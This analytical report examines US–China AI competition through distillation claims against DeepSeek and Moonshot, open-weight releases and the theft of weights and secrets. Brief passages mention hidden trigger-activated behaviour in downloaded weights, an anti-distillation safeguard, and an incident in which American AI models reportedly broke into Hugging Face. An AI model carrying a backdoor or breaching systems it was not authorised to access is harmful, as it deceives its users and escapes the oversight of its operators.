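The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI puts dates in many of its version names, and *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) lists versions of GPT-4o from 13 May 2024, GPT-4.1 mini from 14 April 2025 and GPT-5 from 7 August 2025. The right-hand column below gives the first DeepSeek release at least four weeks after each teacher model, which is a generous assumption about how fast DeepSeek could use new data.

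| Teacher on the agencies' list | Released | First DeepSeek model it could have helped train |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | V3, December 2024 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3-0324, March 2025 |
| "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", if these are GPT-4.1 mini and nano | April 2025 | R1-0528, May 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | R1-0528, May 2025 |
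| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.1-Terminus, September 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

Of the models on the list, DeepSeek could have trained the original V3 and R1 on outputs from only GPT-4 and GPT-4o, plus GPT-4o mini if that is what the agencies mean by "GPT-4 Mini". None of these is a reasoning model. OpenAI's o1, the obvious teacher for a model like R1, isn't on the list.

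The rest of the list makes sense only if the agencies also mean later versions of V3 and R1, which DeepSeek released under the same names. When DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, Sam Paech, a developer who compares models' writing styles, thought its wording had moved away from OpenAI's models and towards Gemini. This outside evidence is weak, but the dates are consistent with it.

The advisory also lists the skills that DeepSeek extracted, including legal work, creative and occupational writing, coaching, answering questions and agentic functions. The list doesn't include competition maths and programming, for which R1 became known. If the list is right, American models may have made DeepSeek's models better assistants without being the source of R1's reasoning.

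#### How much of the accusation survives

It is well established that RL without example traces can turn V3's base model into a strong reasoner. DeepSeek released R1-Zero's weights, and other teams have used similar methods successfully on other models. DeepSeek's own account also establishes that V3 learned from some text written by OpenAI's models.

DeepSeek employees probably also collected outputs from OpenAI's models deliberately in 2024, since OpenAI has maintained this accusation and gave Congress more detail in 2026. Whether those outputs were used to train the original V3 or R1 is unknown. Anthropic's evidence about DeepSeek's July 2026 campaign is irrelevant to that question, because R1 was already a year and a half old by then.

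An auditor could test the accusation by comparing OpenAI's records of the answers the suspected accounts received in 2024 with the examples DeepSeek used to fine-tune V3 and R1. Long passages that match word for word would prove distillation. Without such matches, the accusation would look much weaker, though DeepSeek could have rewritten the answers before training on them.

### Kimi K3

The accusation against K3 is more specific. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling, on a large scale, Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful generally available model. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the charge, calling the data "significant".

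#### Thirty-seven days

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July, 37 days later. Fable was unavailable for about half of that time. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the Trump administration placed export controls on it, citing security concerns. Anthropic suspended access on 12 June and restored it on 1 July, according to a notice quoted by Willison (2026). That left about three days in June and 15 in July when Moonshot could have used Fable before launching K3.

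Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, made fun of the accusation on these grounds. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 quotes him in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* (roughly, "White House official accuses Kimi of copying Anthropic, Kimi employee hits back"). Xia said that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have researched, distilled, trained and released a frontier model in 15 days, which would be a Guinness record. He left out the three days in June. Kratsios also didn't need to claim that Moonshot did all this in 15 days, because a company can train a nearly finished model on a new teacher's answers.

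Kimi (2026), Moonshot's launch post for K3, does not give the number of training tokens or the compute, so this estimate is rough. Moonshot trained the previous model on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025). K3 uses 104 billion weights for each token, so training it on the same amount of text would take about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Ten thousand chips, each managing 300 trillion operations per second, would need 37 days, the entire interval between the two launches. Moonshot must therefore have pretrained all or nearly all of K3 before Fable existed. According to the launch post, an early version of K3 did most of the team's optimisation of low-level chip code late in development.

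Fine-tuning is much quicker. A million examples of 10,000 tokens each come to ten billion tokens, and a thousand of the same chips could train K3 on them in about six hours. Generating the examples with Fable would cost $500,000 at its list price of $50 per million output tokens. So neither compute nor money rules out adding Fable's answers late in K3's training.

The training that follows fine-tuning is a harder constraint on the timeline. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, argues that supervised fine-tuning is only the start of a long process, and that Fable 5 "likely had no impact as a distillation teacher" for K3. According to third-party notes on Moonshot's technical report, published as *Kimi K3* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, Moonshot first fine-tuned the model, then used reinforcement learning to train nine expert versions, and finally combined them into one model.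 If Fable's answers went into the fine-tuning, Moonshot had to either collect them in June and finish the remaining training in about five weeks, or collect them in July and finish in two.

Moonshot could have used Fable's answers more easily for a last round of corrections, or for writing and checking tasks. The answers could have been "significant" data in that sense, but it would be strange to call them the basis of K3. The dates don't rule out the use of Fable's answers in Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October, and Lambert accepts that Fable could help later models.

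#### What Moonshot built itself

Some of the researchers whom Shen interviewed after Kratsios's accusation pointed to K3's technical innovations. The two main ones are Kimi Delta Attention and Attention Residuals. A standard language model compares each token with every earlier token, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. In most of K3's layers, Moonshot replaced these comparisons with Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a running memory of fixed size, so the computation grows in proportion to the length. Attention Residuals let a layer draw more on some earlier layers than on others, instead of receiving a plain sum of all their outputs as it normally would.

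Kimi reports that these and other changes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning compute into ability. Outsiders can't verify that number without repeating expensive training runs, but they can inspect the design. Raschka writes in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that K3 omits the usual method of marking the order of tokens, and that he knows of no earlier frontier-level model that omits it throughout.

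Moonshot can't have distilled this design from Claude's answers, because they don't show how Claude's layers work. Moonshot had also published both techniques before Fable came out. Although Moonshot calls the last stage of training distillation, that stage is equally hard to attribute to Claude. The teacher models were Moonshot's own nine experts, and Claude couldn't have been one because the method needs probabilities that Anthropic's API doesn't return.

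Moonshot's public denial could be true even if the company also fine-tuned K3 on Claude's answers. On 21 July, Huang Zhenxin, who runs its enterprise business, rejected the rumour that K3 was a "distilled small model". 李 (2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (roughly, "Kimi K3 takes off, Moonshot responds to the controversy"), reports that he credited the jump in performance to original architecture and not to copying an existing model. He also said that the company's optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, gets as much out of 20 trillion tokens of data as others get out of 40 trillion. The same article reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI, who attacked K3 for undermining the returns on frontier models, accepted that distillation couldn't account for its performance.

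#### Opus is the likelier teacher

Anthropic's September report fits a different version of the accusation. According to the report, Moonshot took reasoning traces from its saved exchanges with Claude to train its models, and Opus received the vast majority of the customer requests that Moonshot relayed in one ten-day period. Opus models had been available for months, so Moonshot could have used their traces to fine-tune K3 on a normal schedule. Some of the 23 million exchanges that Anthropic counted from May to July came too late for K3, but Moonshot had also been collecting Claude's answers before February.

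The agencies' list of Moonshot's teacher models includes no Anthropic model released between Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025, and Fable 5. The newest Opus model on the list is 4.1.

Fable's safeguards might explain part of the disagreement, though this is only a guess. Anthropic announced at the launch that when its classifiers flagged a request to Fable as distillation, Claude Opus 4.8 would answer instead. If Moonshot sent requests to Fable and received answers from Opus, the agencies could have recorded the requests and Anthropic the answers.

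Requests from Moonshot to Fable wouldn't prove distillation, because they could have come from benchmarking. Moonshot's launch post compares K3 with Fable on dozens of tests, and Moonshot or a third party ran Fable for several of them.

The earlier claim about K2 does not have this problem. The agencies write that Moonshot trained K2 on data from GPT-4o, which had been out for over a year when K2 appeared in July 2025. But they give no evidence, and data from an older chat model would have done little to train K2 for the long, tool-using tasks it was designed for.

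#### Which records would settle it

K3's architecture was Moonshot's own, and nearly all of its pretraining came before Fable. Moonshot probably fine-tuned K3 partly on reasoning traces from Claude Opus, given what Anthropic found and how much trouble Moonshot took to get the traces. It is unknown whether Moonshot also trained K3 on any of Fable's answers, but the timing makes a large contribution from them unlikely. Nobody outside Moonshot knows how much worse K3 would be without Claude.

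Moonshot could answer the charge about Fable with a dated training log. If it finished fine-tuning K3 before 9 June and added no outside data afterwards, the agencies are wrong. Anthropic could also publish how many tokens of Fable's output it traces to Moonshot, and on which days. It keeps all Fable traffic for 30 days and then deletes nearly all of it, so it should still have had the July records when Kratsios made his accusation. The records for the three days in June were already more than 30 days old, so Anthropic would still have had them only if it had flagged them as abuse.

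To measure Claude's contribution, Moonshot would have to fine-tune the same base model again without Claude's answers, repeat the reinforcement learning, and publish both sets of scores. It has little reason to use the compute for this, because the result would either embarrass the company or confirm what it already tells its customers.

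## Tracing what open-weight releases give each side

American officials accuse DeepSeek and Moonshot of copying to build R1 and K3, but the companies published the weights of both models, so American companies could download them too. Open release is the easiest of the three channels to observe, because the files and many of the papers are public. Most of what was released this way in 2023 came from the United States, but most now comes from China.

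### What a release contains

A company that downloads an open-weight model can do up to four things with it:

- Run it, for itself or for paying customers, with no risk that the developer will cut off access.
- Train it further, and so skip the cost of pretraining.
- Use it as a teacher, with its reasoning and probabilities in full view.
- Learn how the developer built it, if the developer also publishes a technical paper.

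Licences differ on distillation, the use of one model's outputs to train another. DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows it. Meta didn't let developers use Llama's outputs to improve other models until July 2024, and then only if the new model's name began with "Llama".

Developers usually keep back the training data and most of what they learned from failed experiments, although DeepSeek's R1 paper describes two approaches that didn't work. Downloading a model also doesn't provide the compute needed to run it. Even at four bits per weight, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of ten Nvidia H200 chips before the model processed any text.

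Cheung and Wang (2026) report in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that a senior engineer at Zhipu uses this last point to argue that publishing China's largest models changes little for Chinese security. He says that few people have enough compute to run the models on a threatening scale, and that the United States, which has enough, already has stronger models. His argument is reasonable about rival states but less reassuring about criminals, who can rent a few dozen chips by the hour.

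### From Llama to Yi and ChatBIT

In November 2023 the Beijing start-up 01.AI released Yi-34B, which topped a ranking of open base models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. An outside developer noticed that Yi used Llama's architecture with two components renamed. 01.AI called the renaming an oversight and restored the original names.

An architecture is the plan of a model's layers and contains none of the model's knowledge, so 01.AI still had to train its own 34 billion weights on about three trillion tokens. Using Llama's architecture let 01.AI skip the experiments needed to find a reliable design and use software that others had written for Llama. Meta had itself assembled most of that design from published parts, including a method for marking the order of tokens that came from a company in Shenzhen.

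In November 2024, Reuters reported a case that alarmed Washington. Six Chinese researchers, some from the Chinese military's main research academy, had turned a Llama model with 13 billion weights into a military tool called ChatBIT. They fine-tuned it to process intelligence and answer questions for operational decisions. Meta's licence banned military use, but Meta couldn't enforce the ban on people who already had the files. Meta called the Llama model outdated, and its head of AI research noted that the researchers had used only about 100,000 military dialogue records. Within days, Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies.

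ChatBIT is good evidence that a licence can't control downloaded weights. It is poor evidence that Llama cost the United States much of its lead, because Alibaba had released a Qwen model of about the same size in 2023 and the researchers could have started from that. By January 2025, Llama was one option among several. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into six smaller models, it used Qwen as the base for four and Llama for two. (USCC lists R1 itself as built on Qwen and Llama, but that is true only of these smaller versions.)

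American open releases contribute much less to Chinese developers today. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026; roughly, "For seven months, American open models have copied China's homework") summarises Hugging Face's summer report. In each of the first seven months of 2026, the largest new Chinese open model had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion weights. In five of those months, the largest original American model had fewer than 130 billion. Most American open models above 100 billion weights were Chinese models that American companies had fine-tuned, compressed or adapted to particular chips.

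Chinese developers can still learn something from American releases, mainly about training data, because the Allen Institute for AI published the data for Olmo 3 and Chinese companies rarely publish theirs.

### What American developers take from China

Epoch AI cites two of DeepSeek's methods as signs of excellent research taste. The first reduces the memory a model needs while it writes. A model keeps a record of every earlier token so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new one. In a standard design, each attention head (a unit that looks back over the text) stores two lists of numbers per token. With DeepSeek-V3's 128 heads and 128 numbers in each list, every layer would store

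2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token.

DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention stores one compressed list, from which the model can work out what each head needs, and a few numbers for position:

512 + 64 = 576 numbers per token.

This is 57 times less memory, so the same chips can serve more users or handle longer texts. The advantage over rival models is smaller, since most of them already save memory in simpler ways.

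The second method is GRPO, the reinforcement learning (RL) procedure behind R1-Zero. The usual procedure at the time trained a second model, often as large as the first, to predict how well an answer would do. GRPO avoids the need for that model by comparing a group of answers with one another. DeepSeek published the method in February 2024, but it drew little attention until R1 came out 11 months later. About three weeks after that, the Allen Institute released a model trained with GRPO. A laboratory can adopt a published method quickly once it believes the method works.

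The leading closed laboratories rarely describe their architectures, so it is harder to say what they have taken. USCC credits R1 with popularising two features that are now standard in frontier models: step-by-step reasoning and very large mixture-of-experts designs, in which only a few of a model's many sub-networks process each token. DeepSeek didn't invent either one. USCC accepts this for mixture-of-experts, and OpenAI had released o1, a step-by-step reasoning model, four months before R1.

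#### Inkling

The best-documented American case is Inkling, an open-weight model that the start-up Thinking Machines released in July 2026. The company, led by former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati, trained Inkling's 975 billion weights from scratch on 45 trillion tokens, but used a Chinese design for part of the model and Chinese data for part of the training.

Thinking Machines says its mixture-of-experts design "largely follows DeepSeek-V3". In each mixture-of-experts layer, a router picks six of 256 experts for each token, and two more experts handle every token. If the router keeps choosing the same few, the rest learn very little. Developers used to correct this with a penalty in the training objective, which could interfere with learning the actual task. DeepSeek instead adjusts each expert's chance of selection, raising it when the expert has too little work and lowering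 it when it has too much. Thinking Machines does the same, but it didn't adopt DeepSeek's attention method.

Thinking Machines started post-training by fine-tuning its model Inkling on "synthetic data generated by open-weights models including Kimi K2.5", which is Moonshot's model. This fine-tuning took a small fraction of the compute, and most of the rest went into reinforcement learning, with over 30 million attempts. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) places the Kimi data in the "final training phase", which is post-training as a whole, and the fine-tuning was the first step of that phase.

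Anthropic accuses Moonshot of using Claude's answers in much the same way, though Anthropic forbids the practice and Moonshot permits it. Inkling also outscored Kimi K2.5 on some tests. It scored 63.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, compared with 51.3% for K2.5, though K2.5 did better on difficult academic questions when both models could use tools. Sequoia Capital describes a longer route, from American frontier models to Chinese open-weight models through alleged extraction, and then to Western developers. If Kimi K2.5 was trained on Claude's answers, some of what Inkling gained from K2.5 originated at Anthropic, though nobody has measured how much.

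Other American companies skip pretraining and build on Chinese open-weight models. Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that its customer service agent relied heavily on Qwen. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a programming tool, acknowledged that it had built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, and an employee said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total training compute. Sequoia believes that most American AI start-ups now use Chinese open weights somewhere in their products.

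### Whether open releases erase a lead

When a developer releases a model's weights, it gives up whatever lead that model gave it over anyone with the chips to run it. It keeps any lead that rests on models it hasn't released. The American lead in capability rests on Claude, GPT and Gemini, whose strongest versions are all closed, and American open-weight models are well behind them. Thinking Machines published these scores for Inkling and three other models:

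| Test | Inkling (US, open) | Nemotron 3 Ultra (US, open) | GLM-5.2 (China, open) | Claude Fable 5 (US, closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only | 29.7% | 26.6% | 40.1% | 53.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 54.3% | 46.4% | 62.1% | 80.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 63.8% | 56.4% | 82.7% | 84.6% |

Z.ai would have gained little from either American open model in these areas. It might have learned something from Inkling about audio or forecasting, which Thinking Machines specifically trained it for. Chinese developers had more to gain from Meta's releases in 2023, when they had few strong models of their own, but even then Llama 2 was well behind GPT-4. American open releases probably helped Chinese companies get started, but they can't explain why those companies are close to the closed frontier in 2026.

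When a developer with less compute publishes a method, it lets larger rivals regain the lead that the method had narrowed. Suppose an American company has ten times Moonshot's compute, and Moonshot finds improvements that make its training 2.5 times as efficient, the gain it reports for K3 over K2. While only Moonshot has the improvements, the American company's effective advantage falls from tenfold to fourfold. Once both companies have them, it returns to tenfold. Moonshot published K3's two main architectural ideas before it launched the model, so American laboratories could start testing them early, though some may already have had equivalents.

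Open release also limits what China would gain by overtaking the US. Moonshot uploaded K3's weights 11 days after the launch. If K3 had been the best model in the world, American companies could then have run it themselves, though Moonshot would still have kept its data, its unpublished know-how and a head start on the next model.

### The lead in use

A country can have the best model and still lose developers to cheaper ones. In *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, Munga (2026) describes the spread of AI as a second race that Washington is missing, and writes that African developers choose models for affordability, access and agency. The warning from Williams at the Center for Strategic and International Studies about cheaper, open rivals concerns this second race. According to Brookings' *Why Washington fears China’s open source AI*, Chinese open-source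 models offer roughly 90% of an American model's capabilities for a fraction of the cost.

Open-weight models can cost far less than closed ones. According to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026) (roughly, "Chinese models lead global open-source AI, two to five months behind closed models"), GLM-5.2 beat Claude Fable 5 in a test of designing single web pages. GLM-5.2 costs $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable.

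#### Downloads

China is clearly ahead in downloads. Chinese models account for 41% of all downloads on Hugging Face, according to Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face CEO*. Chinese state media, citing Hugging Face, report that developers downloaded Qwen over three billion times in the six months to August, compared with 418 million times for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's (Zhang (2026), *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*). The Communist Party's newspaper cites a Chinese ministry's count of over ten billion total downloads of Chinese open models (人民日报 (2026), *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次*, roughly "Chinese models lead the global open-source ecosystem").

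These download counts are weak evidence about frontier models. 华尔街见闻 reports that, among models whose size Hugging Face knows, those with under a billion weights account for 83% of all downloads to date and those with over 100 billion account for 1%. One team's automated systems can also download the same file thousands of times.

Counts of what developers build are more informative. Sequoia cites an estimate that Qwen's share of new fine-tuned and adapted open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026) reports that 49.3% of the models South Korean developers published on Hugging Face between January and August were built on a Chinese model and 35.9% on an American one. The Chinese share was 1.2% in 2023. Singapore's national AI programme also built its model for South-East Asian languages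 on Qwen.

#### Paid and everyday use

Customers of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, used 119.1 trillion tokens from Chinese models in the week of 9 to 15 November. That is about 17 trillion a day, compared with over 500 trillion a day used by people in China. People's Daily (人民日报) reports that Chinese models had led on OpenRouter for 29 weeks in a row. Epoch AI considers OpenRouter's rankings somewhat misleading, because most people who use Claude don't go through it.

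Open models do get substantial use in the United States. In June, they handled nearly a third of the AI requests on Vercel, an American platform for web developers, according to 龙's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* (roughly, "At 41%, China's open models overtake America's in downloads"). Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, an American company that hosts open models, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. But these figures cover open models from every country, and the Fireworks figure is from the summer, while the OpenAI figure is from the spring.

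American companies still lead among consumers outside China and in revenue. Huxiu cites a ranking in which ChatGPT's website had 2.7 times the traffic of Google's Gemini, the runner-up. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's revenue at over $65 billion a year. Unlike a lead in downloads, that revenue pays for compute.

USCC argues that wide use will eventually improve Chinese models, because adoption brings further development and more adoption. It expects the greatest benefit from Chinese factories, whose machines produce data that American companies can't easily get. The argument about factories is more convincing than the one about adoption, because a foreign company that runs Qwen on its own computers sends Alibaba no data, and one that rents the model from Fireworks pays most of the money to Fireworks. Alibaba does get improvements that outsiders publish, influence over technical standards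 and perhaps some cloud customers. China leads in use, but so far there is little sign that this is turning into a lead in capability.

### The dispute over American open models

Large American companies have become warier of open releases. According to Epoch AI, Mark Zuckerberg called open-source AI "the path forward" in July 2024, but by April 2026 Meta was planning to launch its next generation of models closed and offer open versions "eventually".

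Several writers want the United States to reverse this. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) calls Chinese laboratories the global default for open-weight AI and proposes a safe harbour (legal protection) for American developers who release weights. Clément Delangue, head of Hugging Face, complains that American laboratories build in isolation. Stan supports this complaint by citing an incident this summer in which American models broke into Hugging Face and the company used a Chinese model to investigate.

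Sequoia worries most about dependence on China. A company can keep using a Chinese model it has downloaded indefinitely, but it relies on China for the next one. It also can't prove that the weights contain no hidden behaviour activated by a secret trigger. Sequoia proposes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell vetted Western companies the right to train on their models' outputs, subject to audits and with the most dangerous skills left out. Sequoia invests in AI start-ups and would benefit from such a market, but the proposal would let American developers train on strong models' outputs without making the weights public.

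Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that if the world builds on open models anyway, it would be better for the most popular ones to have good safeguards. Thinking Machines' results give this some support. On a test of adversarial requests about weapons and violence, Inkling scored 78.0% for safe behaviour and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra 77.6%. Kimi K2.5 scored 54.1% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 36.0%, but GLM-5.2 reached 71.3%, so country alone doesn't explain the differences. On blunter harmful requests, all of them scored above 98%.

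The case against release starts with the fact that users can often remove an open model's safeguards easily, which Hedlin concedes. Developers also can't recall the weights. If someone finds a year later that a model helps with building a pathogen, its developer can block those requests if the model is closed but can only warn people if it is open. Better safeguards in American open models would therefore protect ordinary users more than they would hinder determined attackers.

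How much an American release adds to the danger depends on what people can already download. A model weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro would give attackers little that Moonshot hasn't already given them, but a model well ahead of it would help them more, and nobody could undo the release. American companies could still release some fairly recent models without adding much danger, because the first closed models to match Kimi were about two months old when Moonshot published its weights. But releasing one of those models would expose its hidden reasoning and output probabilities, which Chinese developers can't currently get through an API. A company worried about distillation therefore has a good reason to train a separate model for open release, as OpenAI did with GPT-oss.

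### Will China keep its best models open?

Chinese companies had business reasons for opening their models. Zhipu kept its flagship model closed in 2024, but its leaders changed their minds after seeing the attention that R1 brought DeepSeek. Li Zixuan, a product director there, said that a company should "expand the cake first and then take a bite of it". He also said that Americans won't accept a Chinese company's API, so Zhipu has to be open to reach them. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* adds that Chinese developers have too few chips to serve many users and train new models at the same time, so open release lets other companies serve the models for them.

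These reasons are weaker for a company with plenty of customers or its own cloud business. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Doubao was China's most popular chatbot this spring, with 155 million weekly users. Alibaba sells Qwen3-Max only through its API. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese reports of a January dispute inside Alibaba between a technical team that wanted to release all weights and managers who cared more about API revenue.

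China's government could also restrict releases. According to Cheung and Wang, the commerce ministry has met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models. At a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court in May, the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed three tiers of regulation. Developers would only have to register basic open models. Frontier models would need a security assessment and fall under export controls, and the most sensitive models would normally stay closed.

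None of this is law, and official statements are mixed. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping, in a speech in Shanghai the day after K3's launch, urged his audience to "encourage open-source" but also called for monitoring and early-warning systems. Moonshot still published K3.1 Pro's full weights in November.

If China stopped releasing the weights of its best models, American products built on Kimi or Qwen would keep working but gradually fall behind, as Sequoia points out. The start-ups that rely on them would suffer most, and OpenAI and Anthropic might gain customers. Chinese companies would lose much of their foreign following. But if one of them then overtook the American laboratories, its rivals would no longer get the model within weeks.

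## Assessing theft of weights and trade secrets

Theft is the hardest of the three channels to assess from public evidence, because thieves hide it and victims have little reason to announce it. A thief's potential gain is easier to judge, and depends on whether the thief takes a model's weights, the code and chip designs behind it, or the know-how of the people who built it.

### What each kind of theft is worth

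#### Weights

Someone who steals a model's weights does not have to train the model. To use it, the thief needs only chips to run it and knowledge of its architecture, which the thief may be able to work out from the weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American policy research organisation RAND. The report cites a reported cost of $78 million for training GPT-4, and an estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens for running such a model.

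Someone who stole a model's weights could use the model in all the ways that a company can use an open-weight one, but would likewise lack the training data and the lessons of failed experiments. Serving millions of customers would take far more chips than running a few copies, and a company that openly sold a stolen Claude would risk discovery. An intelligence agency could use the stolen model in secret, which might matter a great deal without changing any published measure of China's lag.

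Stolen weights lose value quickly because they stay the same while the leader releases better models. They stop giving a follower an advantage once its own models catch up.

#### Code and chip designs

Training code saves engineers time, but they usually have to adapt it to their own chips and network. A chip design is of little use without a factory that can make the chip. TSMC in Taiwan makes Google's AI chips, and American export controls stop Chinese companies from ordering comparable ones there. A Chinese company with Google's designs would therefore have to rework them for less advanced factories at home.

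Chip designs keep their value longer than weights, because a new generation of chips takes years to develop. The software that makes thousands of chips work as one computer may be useful sooner, especially to a company building large clusters for the first time.

#### Know-how

Stolen weights provide only one model, but a training method can improve every later model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND report, gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who obtained the method before it was published would have had no model to run, but could have improved every model they trained afterwards.

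A thief still needs compute, data and skilled engineers to apply a stolen method. Knowing which ideas are worth trying also helps, since even a published method such as DeepSeek's GRPO can go largely unused until its use in a strong model shows that it works.

According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, some methods give an advantage for weeks and others for years. They also cite a finding that between 2012 and 2023 the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, three months of better methods are worth

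2^(3/8) ≈ 1.30,

or about 30% more from the same chips. A full year's methods would be worth 2.8 times as much compute. These are averages, and a single idea such as training models to reason at length can be worth much more. The calculation also assumes that a follower three months behind in results is three months behind in methods. A Chinese company with a tenth of its rival's compute may be behind mainly because of the compute, in which case it has less to learn.

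Much know-how moves legally through ordinary job changes. California, where most American AI companies are based, doesn't enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. In 2025, for example, ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui, a former Google vice-president, to lead AI research, and Tencent hired the former OpenAI researcher Yao Shunyu. An employee may take general skill and experience to a new job but not an employer's trade secrets, and the two are often hard to distinguish. Experts at a RAND workshop pointed out that an important idea can also leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

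### A three-month follower steals the newest weights

Suppose a Chinese company is three months behind an American one and steals its newest model on the day the American company finishes it. Suppose also that the thief learns nothing about how to build the next model, and that both companies keep improving at the same steady pace. The table gives the lag in months.

| Months after the theft | Stolen model | Thief's own best model | Better of the two |
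|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

The lag falls to zero on the day of the theft, then climbs back to three months over the next quarter. It stays there through the sixth month because the thief has switched to its own newer models. Over the half-year, the lag averages 2.25 months, about three weeks shorter than it would have been without the theft.

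A company that started a year behind would gain much more. Six months after the same theft, the stolen model would be six months behind the frontier, while the company's own models would still be 12 months behind. Weight theft therefore helps least the close followers that most accounts of the race focus on. It would help them more if American companies kept private models far better than their public ones, since the thief would also gain the difference between the two.

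The assumption that the thief learns nothing is a little strict, because weights reveal some design choices and the thief could train the stolen model further or use it to help with research. Suppose the theft speeds up the thief's own progress by a quarter until the thief's models match the stolen one. That happens after 2.4 months, and the lag then stays at 2.4 months instead of returning to three.

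#### Why forecasts give weight theft a large role

Two widely read forecasts assume a much larger effect on research. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that protecting secret methods was more urgent at the time than protecting weights. He expected weights to become critical once a model could do the work of an AI researcher, because a country that stole such a model could use it to automate its own research.

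In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025, China steals the weights of a model that has tripled the leading American company's rate of algorithmic progress. The theft takes place in early 2027, and a Chinese company then uses its copy of the model for research.

A simple calculation shows why this would matter so much. Suppose the leader triples its pace and the follower, three months behind, doesn't speed up. In six months the leader makes 18 months of progress at the old rate and the follower makes six, so the gap grows from three months to 15. If the follower steals the model and speeds up just as much, the gap stays at three months, so the theft is worth a year of progress at the old rate.

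To benefit from a stolen AI researcher, a Chinese company would need enough compute to run it at scale and test its ideas, and Chinese companies lack that compute. The Chinese company in *AI 2027* also has less compute than its American rival. Chinese developers already get some research help from Claude through disguised accounts, so stolen weights would add most if American companies kept their best research models for themselves.

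### Linwei Ding and Google's secrets

The best-known criminal case about AI secrets and China concerns infrastructure; prosecutors did not accuse the defendant of taking model weights. Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*. The files described Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that combines thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training large models.

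While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of Rongshu, a Chinese company, and founded another, Zhisuan. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that prosecutors cited documents with plans to replicate and upgrade Google's computing platform for China. Ding also applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, writing that he would help China reach an international level in computing infrastructure. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

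Prosecutors charged Ding with seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires that the thief intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government. His lawyer told the jury that Ding "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The jury convicted him on all 14 counts in January 2026.

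On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven of Ding's espionage convictions because the evidence of intent or knowledge was insufficient, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He upheld the trade-secret convictions but called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). On 1 September, he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing.

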